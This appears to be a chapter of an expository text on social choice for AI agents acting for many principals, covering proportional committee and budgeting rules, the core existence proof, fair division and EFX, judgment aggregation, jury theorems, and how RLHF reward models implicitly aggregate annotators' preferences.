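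An option with a low total distance from voters can still be bad for a minority. Under plurality veto, an option that a bare majority ranks first always wins. In *k-ApprovalVeto*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) study a version in which every voter has k approvals and k vetoes. With k = 3, an option can't win if more than a third of the voters rank it last, but the winner's total distance is only guaranteed to be within 7 times the lowest possible, compared with 3 times under plurality veto. Plurality veto does protect the worst-off voter to some extent, because the largest distance from any voter to its winner is at most three times the smallest that any option could achieve.

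Distortion describes the worst case, which may be rare. Borda has a poor guarantee, but the great majority of Borda winners in Barbaro and Kurella's national surveys were also Condorcet winners, so those winners had a metric distortion of at most 3. The guarantees are most useful to an agent that must choose a rule before knowing anything about its principals and can't ask them for more than rankings. If it can ask for more, one extra question may help more than a better rule. In the two-voter example, the voter standing midway would say they hardly mind which option wins, so the agent could safely choose b.

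## Choosing committees, budgets and divisions of goods

The rules described so far all pick a single option, so people who lose the vote may get nothing they want. When an agent can pick several options, such as the members of a committee or the projects in a city budget, it can give each group of principals a share of the result.

Suppose 90 voters are filling three seats. Sixty approve only candidates a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the other 30 approve only b₁, b₂ and b₃. If the three candidates with the most approvals win, the larger group gets every seat with two thirds of the votes.

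Under proportional approval voting (PAV), which the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, each voter gives a committee 1 point for the first member they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on.

| Committee | Points from the 60 | Points from the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three a's | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Two a's, one b | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| One a, two b's | 60 | 45 | 105 |
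| Three b's | 0 | 55 | 55 |

PAV elects two a's and one b, which matches the sizes of the groups. The exact fractions matter, because if a voter's first representative scored a point and later ones scored nothing, two a's and one b would tie with one a and two b's.

### What each group is owed

Real ballots overlap, so we need a definition of a fair share that works when voters don't fall into separate camps. With n voters and k seats, a quota is n/k voters, which is enough to deserve one seat. In the example, that is 30 people.

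Justified representation requires that whenever a quota of voters all approve the same option, at least one of them approves a committee member. Electing three a's violates this. Extended justified representation requires that whenever ℓ quotas of voters all approve the same ℓ options, at least one of those voters approves at least ℓ committee members.

A guarantee to one member of the group is stronger than it sounds, because the condition applies to every group. If we set that member aside and the rest are still numerous enough, one of them must be satisfied too. PAV meets the extended condition, and the members of such a group approve, on average, more than ℓ − 1 of the winners it selects. PAV's main practical drawback is that finding the best committee is NP-hard.

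### The method of equal shares

In 2020 Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced a faster rule, the method of equal shares, which also satisfies extended justified representation. It gives voters imaginary money that they can spend only on options they approve. For a city budget with approval ballots, it works like this:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. For each project, check whether its supporters have enough money left to pay for it. If they do, split the cost equally among them. Anyone who can't afford an equal part pays everything they have left, and the others cover the difference.
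3. Fund the project for which the largest individual payment is the smallest fraction of the cost. If all supporters can pay equally, this is the project with the most votes.
4. Repeat until no remaining project's supporters can afford it.

*Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* also covers ballots on which people distribute points. As an example with approvals, suppose ten residents have a budget of €1,000, or €100 each.

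| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Library | €420 | Residents 1 to 6 |
| Playground | €450 | Residents 1 to 5 |
| Bicycle racks | €240 | Residents 6 to 9 |
| Garden | €150 | Residents 8 to 10 |

The method funds the library first, and its six supporters pay €70 each. The playground has the next most votes, but its supporters have only €150 left between them, so the method skips it. Resident 6 pays their last €30 for the bicycle racks, and residents 7 to 9 pay €70 each. Residents 8 and 9 pay their last €30 each for the garden, and resident 10 pays €90. Every resident gets at least one project they voted for.

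Most cities use a greedy count, which funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Here it would fund the library and the playground. Residents 1 to 5 would get two projects each, and residents 7 to 10 would get none.

Equal shares can stop while there is still enough money for another project, because the leftover money belongs to voters who don't support the same projects. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes a common solution, in which the city gives every voter one more unit of imaginary money and reruns the method, repeating this until no further project fits the real budget. If a round overspends the real budget, the city uses the previous round's result.

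### What changed in real budgets

The Polish town of Wieliczka first used the method in April 2023, when 6,586 people voted on 64 environmental projects with a budget of 1 million złoty. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023) compares the result with what the greedy count would have chosen from the same ballots. Aarau in Switzerland and Świecie in Poland used the method later that year, according to *Election Results*, a list on a website run by Peters and Skowron.

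| | Equal shares | Greedy count |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters who got none of their projects | 18% | 28% |
| The same, among people who voted for at least two projects | 9% | 15% |
| Average number of a voter's projects funded | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Farthest any resident lives from a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

These are large improvements for about the same money. But the method's inventors were among the analysts, who assumed that people would have voted the same way under either rule. Counting funded projects also favours a rule that funds many cheap ones.

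Aarau used equal shares to spend 50,000 Swiss francs. *Stadtidee*, the city's final report (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), counts about 1,700 voters and 17 winning projects from all parts of the city. The greedy count would have funded only city-wide projects and ones in the central district, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*. By the end of 2024, nine of the projects were complete, five needed more time, and three had failed for practical reasons such as a lack of suitable land.

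*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a Swiss variant that combines individual votes with group decisions. It funded 43 projects, while greedy counts would have funded 33 or 35 with almost the same money. The average grant was 8,812 francs instead of about 11,000. However, *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) finds that equal shares tends to drop some of the four most popular projects that the greedy count would fund. That tradeoff is reasonable if the principals want different things, but not if one expensive project is best for nearly everyone.

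Voters can also gain by free riding under equal shares. In Wieliczka, supporters of an outdoor "green lesson" had 49,998 złoty left for a project that cost 50,000. About half of them had also voted for a popular scheme to restore green areas, which had used up 38,700 złoty of their money. If a few had guessed that this scheme would win anyway and left it off their ballots, both projects could probably have been funded. Peters proved in 2018 that no reasonable committee rule can be strategyproof if it guarantees even a weak form of justified representation.

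### The core

Extended justified representation protects only groups whose members agree on particular options. The core also protects groups whose members approve different options but could all gain by combining their shares of the seats. A group blocks a committee if, for some set of options T, the group contains at least as many quotas of voters as T has options, and every member approves more options in T than on the committee. The core consists of the committees that no group blocks.

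PAV can elect a committee outside the core. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, give an example with three voters and 18 seats. Voters 1 and 2 approve the same ten options, and each also approves one option that nobody else does. Voter 3 approves eight other options. PAV elects the ten shared options and all eight of voter 3's, because an eleventh option for voter 1 or 2 would add only 1/11 of a point, while voter 3's eighth adds 1/8. But voters 1 and 2 make up two thirds of the electorate, so they deserve 12 seats, enough for the ten shared options and both of the extra ones.

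In September 2026, *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that every election has a committee in the core. The question had been open since 2017. Earlier proofs covered only special cases, such as elections with up to eight seats, and solver-based searches had found no counterexample.

Their proof gives each voter one unit of money. Voters pay for winners they approve and keep the rest as a reserve. A committee is in the core if there are payments that meet four conditions:

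- Each voter's payments and reserve add up to 1.
- No voter pays more for any one winner than they keep in reserve.
- The supporters of each losing option have less than a quota in reserve between them.
- No winner receives more than a quota.

To see why, suppose a group could block the committee with a set T. We charge each member their existing payment for every winner in T, and their whole reserve for every new option in T that they approve. Each member approves more options in T than in the committee, so we can pair each approved winner they would lose with a new option they approve and have at least one new option left over. By the second condition, each paired new option costs the member at least as much as the winner it replaces. The leftover option costs their full reserve, so each member pays at least 1 in total. But no option in T receives more than a quota, and the new ones receive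 less, so the group is too small to afford T.

PAV corresponds to payments in which each voter divides their money equally among the winners they approve and their reserve. These payments always meet the first three conditions but can violate the fourth. In the example with 18 seats, a quota is 3/18 = 1/6. Voters 1 and 2 each pay 1/11 for every shared option, so each of these options receives 2/11, which is too much. If they each pay 1/12 instead, each has 1/6 left in reserve. Voter 1 then has a full quota for the extra option that only voter 1 approves, which violates the third condition. Equal shares can instead fail because voters may spend all their money and leave no reserve.

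The new rule, the harmonic entropy rule, makes payments as even as possible without overcharging anyone. It scores how evenly each voter's money is spread, and picks the committee whose payments can reach the highest total score while meeting the first, second and fourth conditions. An equal split into d amounts scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), which is the voter's PAV score.

To score an uneven split, we create a new amount by taking money from the largest amounts until they equal the new one, and repeat this until all the amounts are equal. The uneven split's score is the score of the final equal split minus the sum of the largest amounts before each step. For example, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 become six equal amounts after three steps and score about 1.30, compared with 1.5 for three equal amounts.

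With this scoring, a voter who takes one such step to pay for an additional winner raises their score by exactly their reserve. If the supporters of a losing option had at least a quota in reserve, adding that option would therefore raise the total score by at least a quota. (If the supporters would pay too much for it, a mixture of the old and new payments works.) The committee would then have k + 1 members sharing at most n units of money, so at least one would receive no more than n/(k + 1). Becker and colleagues show that, with suitable payments, removing that member lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1), which is less than a quota. The swap would thus produce a higher-scoring committee of the original size, so the highest-scoring committee must meet the third condition as well.

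Finding the highest-scoring committee is NP-hard, but the proof works for any committee that no single swap improves by much. A computer can find one by starting with any committee and repeatedly making swaps that raise the score by at least a set amount, using linear programming to calculate the scores. With ten seats, this takes at most 644 swaps, however many people vote.

The payments also let an agent justify its choice. Checking directly that no group blocks a committee is computationally hard, but anyone who sees the payments can quickly check the four conditions.

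GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long session with the researchers, who originally wanted only an approximate result. The ABCVotingLean project has verified the existence theorem in Lean.

The theorem covers approval ballots and options that each take one seat. If people can value options by different amounts, the core may be empty. Suppose six people choose three of six options. Three of them care only about x, y and z, and their rankings form a Condorcet cycle. The other three have a similar cycle over the remaining options. Whichever three options are chosen, one of these trios gets at most one of its own. Two of its members then prefer the same alternative, and their share of the seats, one of the three, is enough to choose it.

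*Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) adapts the harmonic entropy rule to such preferences and to projects with different costs. If nobody values any project at more than 1, the adapted rule guarantees that no group can afford an alternative that makes every member better off by 1 or more. The guarantee is strong when people get many projects they like, but weak when they get only one or two.

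### Dividing goods

Every voter can benefit from the same park, but each object in an inheritance goes to one person. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. This is impossible if the only object is a piano that two heirs both want, so researchers study weaker conditions. Envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1, allows envy only if removing one good from the other person's bundle would end it.

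If a bundle is worth the sum of its goods, taking turns to pick achieves EF1. Other people may envy whoever picks first. But if we ignore that person's first pick, everyone else picks before them in every round. Taking turns can still be inefficient, because it ignores how much people value each good.

Maximum Nash welfare avoids this by choosing the division with the highest product of people's values. He and Tao (2026) note in *EFX for Additive Chores* that this division is both EF1 and Pareto-optimal when values are additive. If one person still envied another no matter which single good we removed from the other's share, moving a suitable good from that share to the envious person would raise the product.

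Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX) is stricter, because removing any one good from the other person's bundle must end the envy. In this example, Cara and Dan divide three goods.

| Good | Value to Cara | Value to Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Piano | 10 | 10 |
| Lamp | 2 | 1 |
| Desk | 1 | 8 |

Maximum Nash welfare gives Cara the piano and the lamp and gives Dan the desk, for a product of 12 × 8 = 96. Removing the piano from Cara's share would end Dan's envy, but removing the lamp would not, so the division satisfies EF1 but not EFX. Moving the lamp to Dan achieves EFX but lowers the product to 90. Dan still envies Cara a little, but removing the piano, now her only good, would end his envy.

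### Whether EFX is always possible

Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues proved in *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) that three people dividing eight goods may have no EFX division. The values in their example aren't additive, because goods can overlap, like two textbooks that cover some of the same topics. The eight goods are two each of types A, B and C, plus x and y. Each person has their own type. They most prefer a pair made up of a good of that type and y, then one good of each of the other two types, then a good of their own type and x.

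If only pairs mattered, there would be one kind of EFX division. In it, the first person, whose type is A, gets A and y, the second gets B, C, C and x, and the third gets A and B. Akrami and colleagues then make B, C and x together worth more to the first person than any pair, so the first person envies the second even after we remove a C from the second person's goods. They make the same change for the other two people, which keeps the example symmetrical and creates no new EFX division.

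A SAT solver found the first example in which no EFX division exists, but describing it required tables ranking every possible bundle. *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives one simple enough to check by hand. With three people and at most seven goods, an EFX division always exists. With more goods, three people can always achieve EFX if one good may be left out.

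In late November 2026, it was still unknown whether an EFX division always exists for four or more people with additive values. Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation*, list the cases where researchers have proved that one exists, including three people with any number of goods, four people with up to nine goods, and any number of people who have at most three different sets of values between them. With additive values, there is always a division in which each person values their own bundle at no less than about 62% of anyone else's bundle with any one good removed from it.

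Chores are harder to divide than goods. EFX for chores requires that each person would stop envying others if they dropped any one of their own chores. He and Tao proved that this can be impossible for four or more people, even with additive costs. Their example for four people has 13 chores.

| Chores | Cost to persons 1 and 2 | Cost to persons 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three heavy chores | 20 each | 20 each |
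| Five chores of type B | 1 each | 7 each |
| Five chores of type C | 7 each | 1 each |

He and Tao first show that in any EFX division, nobody would have two heavy chores, and the person with none would have at least three chores of each lighter type. If this is person 1, these chores cost them at least 24, or 23 without the easiest, so everybody else's bundle must also cost at least 23 to person 1. The other three people each have a heavy chore that costs 20, so each needs at least 3 more. At most two B's are left, so each of the three needs a C, but at most two C's are left. The same argument works for the other people, with the types swapped where necessary, so no EFX division exists. An agent can still promise them envy-freeness up to one chore, which is always compatible with Pareto-optimality when costs are additive.

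## Combining judgements about facts and principles

Principals can disagree about what is true as well as about what they want, and one judgement can commit them to others. A promotions committee that finds a candidate qualified, experienced and easy to work with can't sensibly say that the candidate fails its criteria. An agent that must give reasons on behalf of several people therefore needs consistent answers. The judgements in this part of the theory are yes-or-no answers, not probabilities.

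### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges are deciding the breach-of-contract case mentioned earlier. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a contract? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Was there a breach? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | Yes | No | No | No |

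The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that it can affect any group that votes on logically connected questions, even when no legal doctrine is involved.

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme example. Three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so each claim wins by two votes to one. If the company acts on those votes, the workers will give up the pay rise even though all three oppose doing so.

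### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't confined to majority voting. They consider rules that accept any combination of complete and consistent individual views, and ask for three things:

- Collective rationality: the group's answers are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on each proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

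No rule meets all these conditions if the questions include two independent propositions and whether both are true.

The table of judges is enough to prove this for a group of three. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there wasn't both a contract and a breach" each have two supporters. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three propositions or none of them. Accepting all three would be contradictory. If the court accepts none, it must accept their opposites by completeness, which is also contradictory because it would find that there was no contract and no breach, but that there were both.

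For a larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge accepts both premises and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the same argument works. With an even number, the judges might split equally on a single question. A proposition and its opposite then have equal support, so the court must accept both or neither.

Systematicity is the most debatable condition. It combines a version of IIA with the requirement to treat all propositions alike, but a court may have good reason to treat "liable" differently from "not liable".

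### Which questions cause the trouble

*Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2016) presents a result by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe on when majority voting gives consistent answers. With an odd number of people, the answers are always consistent exactly when every conflicting set of propositions contains two that conflict with each other. Two conflicting propositions can't both win, because any two majorities share a member, who would have to accept both. But if three propositions conflict only when taken together, a different third of the group can reject each one and accept the other two, so all three win.

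Nehring and Puppe also showed that, on such questions, a rule must be a dictatorship if it satisfies systematicity and collective rationality and never drops a proposition because more people support it.

Later theorems replace systematicity with two weaker conditions. Independence lets the rule treat propositions differently, as long as the group's judgement on each one depends only on people's judgements about it. Unanimity requires the group to accept whatever everyone accepts. Dictatorships are still the only rules that meet both conditions if the propositions have two features. First, a chain of implications leads from every proposition to every other, where each step may use other propositions as background assumptions. Second, some set of jointly conflicting propositions becomes consistent when we negate two of them.

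Rankings of three or more options have both features. We can treat a ranking as a set of judgements such as "x is better than y". If y is better than z, then "x is better than y" implies "x is better than z", and similar implications connect all the other comparisons. The cycle "x is better than y, y is better than z, z is better than x" becomes consistent if we reverse its first two judgements. For rankings, independence is IIA and unanimity is the Pareto condition, so Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows as a special case.

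The contract case lacks the first feature, because "there was no contract" can lead to other negative answers but never to a positive one. A court can therefore avoid dictatorship by answering yes to a question only if every judge does, and no otherwise. In our example, it would find no contract, no breach and no liability. The answers are always consistent and the judges have equal power, but a single judge can block a finding of liability. This might suit a court that badly wants to avoid punishing the innocent, but few others would accept it.

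### Ways out

The premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, so the defendant is liable. The conclusion-based procedure takes a majority vote only on liability, so the defendant is not liable and the court gives no reasons.

Voting on premises is easy, but the group has to agree which propositions are the premises, and people who are surer of the conclusion may prefer to reject a premise. People can also gain by lying. If Judge 2 cares mainly about the verdict, they can deny that there was a contract, and the defendant is no longer liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule prevents this kind of manipulation only if it satisfies independence and extra support for a proposition never counts against it, but the premise-based procedure violates independence.

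Under sequential priority, a group considers questions in a fixed order and decides each by majority vote unless earlier answers already settle it. This suits groups whose decisions accumulate. A political party might promise tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, and then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. But the order can determine the result. If our court votes on the contract and then the breach, it reaches Judge 1's view. If it votes on the contract and then liability, it has to deny the breach, which is Judge 2's view. If it votes on the breach and then liability, it reaches Judge 3's view. An agent should therefore fix the order before it knows how people will vote.

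Distance-based rules select a compromise between the individual judges' answers. The most common one picks the consistent set of answers that differs from the judges' answers in the fewest places in total. When the questions are about which of two options is better, this is the Kemeny rule.

| Possible result | Differs from Judge 1 | Differs from Judge 2 | Differs from Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
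| Contract, breach, liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Here the compromise rule produces a three-way tie. Its result also depends on how the list of questions is drawn up. If the court adds a question equivalent to liability, such as whether the defendant owes damages, the first total rises to 6 and the next two to 5, so the defendant isn't liable. Finding the best set of answers is as hard in the worst case as finding a Kemeny winner, although Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2022) developed practical algorithms that use SAT solvers.

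A group can also require more than a bare majority. If more than two thirds of its members accept each of three propositions, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three and the propositions can't conflict. In general, if the largest set of propositions that conflict only jointly contains k propositions, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the members to accept a proposition guarantees consistency. But the group may then fail to reach a decision. Our three judges would have to be unanimous, and there is no proposition on which they all agree. In a court of 30, 21 judges might accept that there was a contract and 21 that it was breached, while only 12 accept both, so the court would establish both premises without reaching a verdict. If the group must also accept whatever follows from the propositions it accepts, the oligarchies of the Arrow literature return,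 at least for questions as closely connected as rankings.

None of this is necessary if an odd number of judges can be arranged from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle, so the group's answers are consistent if that judge's are. Our judges can't be arranged this way. Their votes on the premises would require Judge 1 to be in the middle, but only Judge 1 finds the defendant liable, so there would be judges who say no on both sides.

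### When a majority is likely to be right

Consistent answers can still be false. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that people are right more than half the time and their errors are independent. For example, if three people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. This probability rises to about 75% with 11 people and about 98% with 101.

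If each person is right only 40% of the time, the theorem works in reverse, and a large majority is almost certainly wrong.

Secret ballots stop voters from copying each other, but voters' judgements still aren't independent if they all believe the same dishonest witness. Suppose that in three quarters of cases the shared evidence is good and each person is right 70% of the time, while in the rest it is misleading and each is right 30% of the time. Each person is right 60% of the time overall, but a group of 101 is right only about 75% of the time, because it is nearly always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

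Shared errors can make a group less accurate than its members. If each person is right 90% of the time in 40% of cases, and 40% of the time in the other 60%, each is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority vote of 101 such people is right only about 41% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a version of the theorem that assumes people's errors are independent once we account for their shared circumstances. It also assumes that their accuracy is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Larger groups then do better, but only up to a limit set by how often the circumstances are misleading. An agent that has already asked 50 people who read the same report will probably learn more from one person with a different source than from 50 more readers. Discussion can also help by spreading evidence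 through the group, though it sometimes spreads a mistake instead.

If the agent knows how much people differ in reliability, simple majority voting isn't the most accurate rule. When errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for the vote of someone who is right with probability p is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). One person who is right 90% of the time should then outvote five who are right 60% of the time, but not six.

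The theorem can also help us choose between voting on premises and voting on conclusions. Suppose there was a contract and a breach, and each of the three judges has an independent 70% chance of being right about each premise. A majority is right about both premises with probability 0.784² ≈ 0.61. But each judge finds both premises true with probability 0.49, so a majority vote on liability is right slightly less than half the time. Adding enough judges makes the premise-based procedure almost always right in this case and the conclusion-based one almost always wrong.

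However, if there was a contract but no breach, the vote on liability is right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for the premise-based procedure. A court that fears wrongly finding people liable could reasonably prefer to vote on liability directly. So could a group whose members judge the conclusion well but can't reliably identify the reasons for it.

People who all want the right answer may still vote against their own judgement. A juror on a nine-person jury who thinks the defendant is guilty might reason that their vote matters only if the other eight are split four to four. In that case four sensible people think the defendant is innocent, which might be enough to change the juror's mind. If all nine reason this way, they acquit somebody they all believe is guilty. Each juror assumes that the others vote honestly, which is false if they all reason this way. An agent can reduce the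 temptation by letting people discuss the evidence before they vote.

### Voting rules as estimates

Rankings can also be evidence about facts, as when several engineers rank designs by safety and there is a true order that they see imperfectly. In Condorcet's model, each voter puts each pair of options in the right order with the same probability p, above one half, and errors are independent. If the true ranking agrees with the voters' comparisons a times and disagrees d times, the probability of those votes is proportional to pᵃ(1 − p)ᵈ. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) shows that the ranking with the most agreements, called the Kemeny ranking, therefore makes the votes most likely.

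In the earlier nine-voter cycle, the Kemeny ranking (y, z, x) agrees with two more of the voters' comparisons than the runner-up (z, x, y) does. If p is 0.6, the votes are (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as likely under the first ranking as under the second.

The most likely ranking may not start with the option most likely to be best, so an agent that needs only the best option should compare each option's chance of being best. Suppose three people rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x. All six possible true rankings are equally likely beforehand, and each person orders any given pair correctly with probability p. The most likely ranking is x, y, z for any p above 0.5. An option's chance of being best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put it first. If p is 0.55, y has a 44% chance of being best and x has 40%. If p is 0.7, x leads by 62% to 37%. So the Borda winner, y, is the better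 guess when voters are barely reliable, and the Condorcet winner, x, is better when they are more reliable.

Young made a more general claim about which option is most likely to be best when p is close to one half or 1, but *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* reports that this part of the analysis appears flawed. It is also doubtful that p is the same for every pair of options, since people seldom confuse the best option with the worst. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* lets p vary, and the resulting rule may reject a Condorcet winner. The statistical argument therefore supports the Kemeny rule only if voters' mistakes follow a particular pattern.

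### Errors and conflicts of interest

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, say the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems is that an objectively correct alternative exists. If two people want different drinks, there may be no error to average out. An agent can check by asking whether people would still disagree if they all had the same evidence and reasoned well. If they would, the disagreement probably reflects a conflict of interests or values.

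The same votes can deserve different treatment depending on the reasons behind them. Suppose five members of a family oppose a new road because they all read the same article about flooding. As evidence about flooding, their five opinions are worth little more than one. But if they oppose it because it would run past their house, five people would suffer from the noise, and the agent should count all five. Expertise is a good reason to give somebody more weight on flooding, but on noise what matters is how much each person has at stake. If the majority is right about flooding, the minority loses nothing by being outvoted, but a minority that has to live with the noise does lose, so proportional rules, compensation or taking turns may be appropriate.

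People can also be wrong about their own interests. If each resident votes for the road plan they think is best for them, and these judgements are fairly accurate and independent, the majority tends to choose the plan that is better for most people. The vote still doesn't measure how much better or worse each plan is for each resident.

Principles are harder to classify, since philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false. The jury theorem requires only a standard settled before the group started deciding, not moral truths that exist independently of people. If the principals have adopted a charter, they can be mistaken about what it requires, so the agent can treat some of their disagreements as errors. If they disagree about what the charter should say, I think it is much riskier to treat the minority's view as an error. Even if there is a correct answer, people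 who grew up in the same culture may share moral mistakes, so a large majority is weaker evidence than it seems.

Many practical disagreements involve both facts and principles. An agent choosing a site for a clinic could ask people with local knowledge how long each journey takes, giving more weight to the answers of more reliable people. It could then ask all the principals how to trade off short journeys for most patients against very long ones for a few. If it asks only where the clinic should go, it can't tell whether someone who chose the northern site is badly informed about the roads or wants the clinic close to their home.

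## Training AI systems on many people's preferences

When people compare two answers from a chatbot, their choices reflect both what they believe and what they want, and developers usually combine these choices without separating beliefs from wants. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, for many such pairs. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores responses so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. Finally, they train the language model to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

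Fitting a single set of scores makes sense if the annotators are imperfect judges of the same thing, like engineers ranking designs by safety. But if they want different things, each score is a compromise between their preferences, and the fitting method determines whose preferences prevail. Fitting the scores is then a way of combining preferences, whether or not the developers think of it as one, with the annotators as principals and the responses as options.

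### Why the fit is a Borda count

The usual reward model uses a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If responses x and y have rewards r(x) and r(y), the formula predicts that an annotator will choose x with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). It predicts an even split when the rewards are equal, and that about 73% of annotators will choose x when r(x) is higher by 1. Developers look for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely.

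Halpern and colleagues explain that the best fit ranks responses by their Borda scores if annotators compare every pair equally often, there is plenty of data, and each response can have any reward. A slight increase in r(x) improves the fit if x wins more of its comparisons than the formula predicts, and worsens it if x wins fewer. So at the best fit, every response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, which is proportional to its Borda score. If we count a comparison of x with itself as a tie, the predicted rate for x is the average of σ(r(x) − r(z)) over all responses z. This average is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher reward.

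Suppose the options on Malkevitch's 55 ballots are five responses to one prompt. D wins 61.8% of its comparisons and E wins 60.9%, so D gets the highest reward. The fitted rewards predict that D will beat E about 51% of the time, although a majority prefers E. If developers train the model to maximise this reward without any penalty, it will always answer with D.

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects treat disagreement as noise and replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Although this looks like data cleaning, it changes the voting rule and reverses the previous result. A response's win rate then depends only on how many majority votes it wins, so the fit follows Copeland's rule and E comes first.

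The last step of RLHF can also magnify a small majority. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original model's probability for each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the response's learned reward, and β is larger when the penalty for departing from the original model is weaker. Suppose there are only two responses, x and y, the original model gives each half the time, and 60% of annotators prefer x. The trained model gives x 60% of the time with β = 1, and 98% of the time with β = 10.

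### Paraphrases and unanimous preferences

Since the idealised fit is a Borda count, adding clones can change which response gets the highest reward. Clones are common in RLHF because a language model often gives the same answer in different words when it generates several responses. Suppose 35% of annotators rank three responses x, y, z, 40% rank them y, z, x, and 25% rank them x, z, y. On average, x wins 60% of its comparisons and y wins 57.5%. If the sample also contains a paraphrase of z that does as well as z against x and y, then x still wins 60% but y wins 63%. So y gets the highest reward, although 60% of annotators like x best.

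Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025, which is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample. In the example, z and its paraphrase would split the weight that z had alone, and x would stay ahead. They proved that with these weights, and a small extra term that keeps rewards from growing too large, adding a near-copy can change the rewards only slightly, provided that people's preferences also change gradually from one response to a similar one. Developers still have to decide what counts as similar, since two medical answers may be almost identical except for the dose.

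Another problem arises because a real reward model calculates rewards from features of the responses. Changing one response's reward changes others, so the model can't give each response whatever reward fits best. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and found that the fitted reward can reverse a preference that everybody shares. The table shows an example adapted from theirs. Two thirds of the annotators value both features equally. The others dislike the first feature and don't care about the second.

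| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| Near-copy of a | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.93 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| Near-copy of b | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of c | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Everyone prefers the near-copy of c to c, but the fitted reward ranks c higher. Most of the comparisons are between responses with very different features, and the best way to predict those is to reward the first feature and almost ignore the second. The unanimous comparison involves such a small difference in features that getting it wrong hardly affects the fit.

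Ge and colleagues proved that such reversals can happen with any loss function in a broad class that includes the Bradley-Terry loss. Every rule that uses only majority preferences also violates the Pareto condition in this setting. The rule they propose instead allows only rankings that some weighted sum of features can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. First place goes to the option with the highest Copeland score among those that can come first in such a ranking, and the rule fills each later place in the same way. Finding the ranking requires solving a modest number of small linear programs, but the rule replaces the usual training method instead of repairing it.

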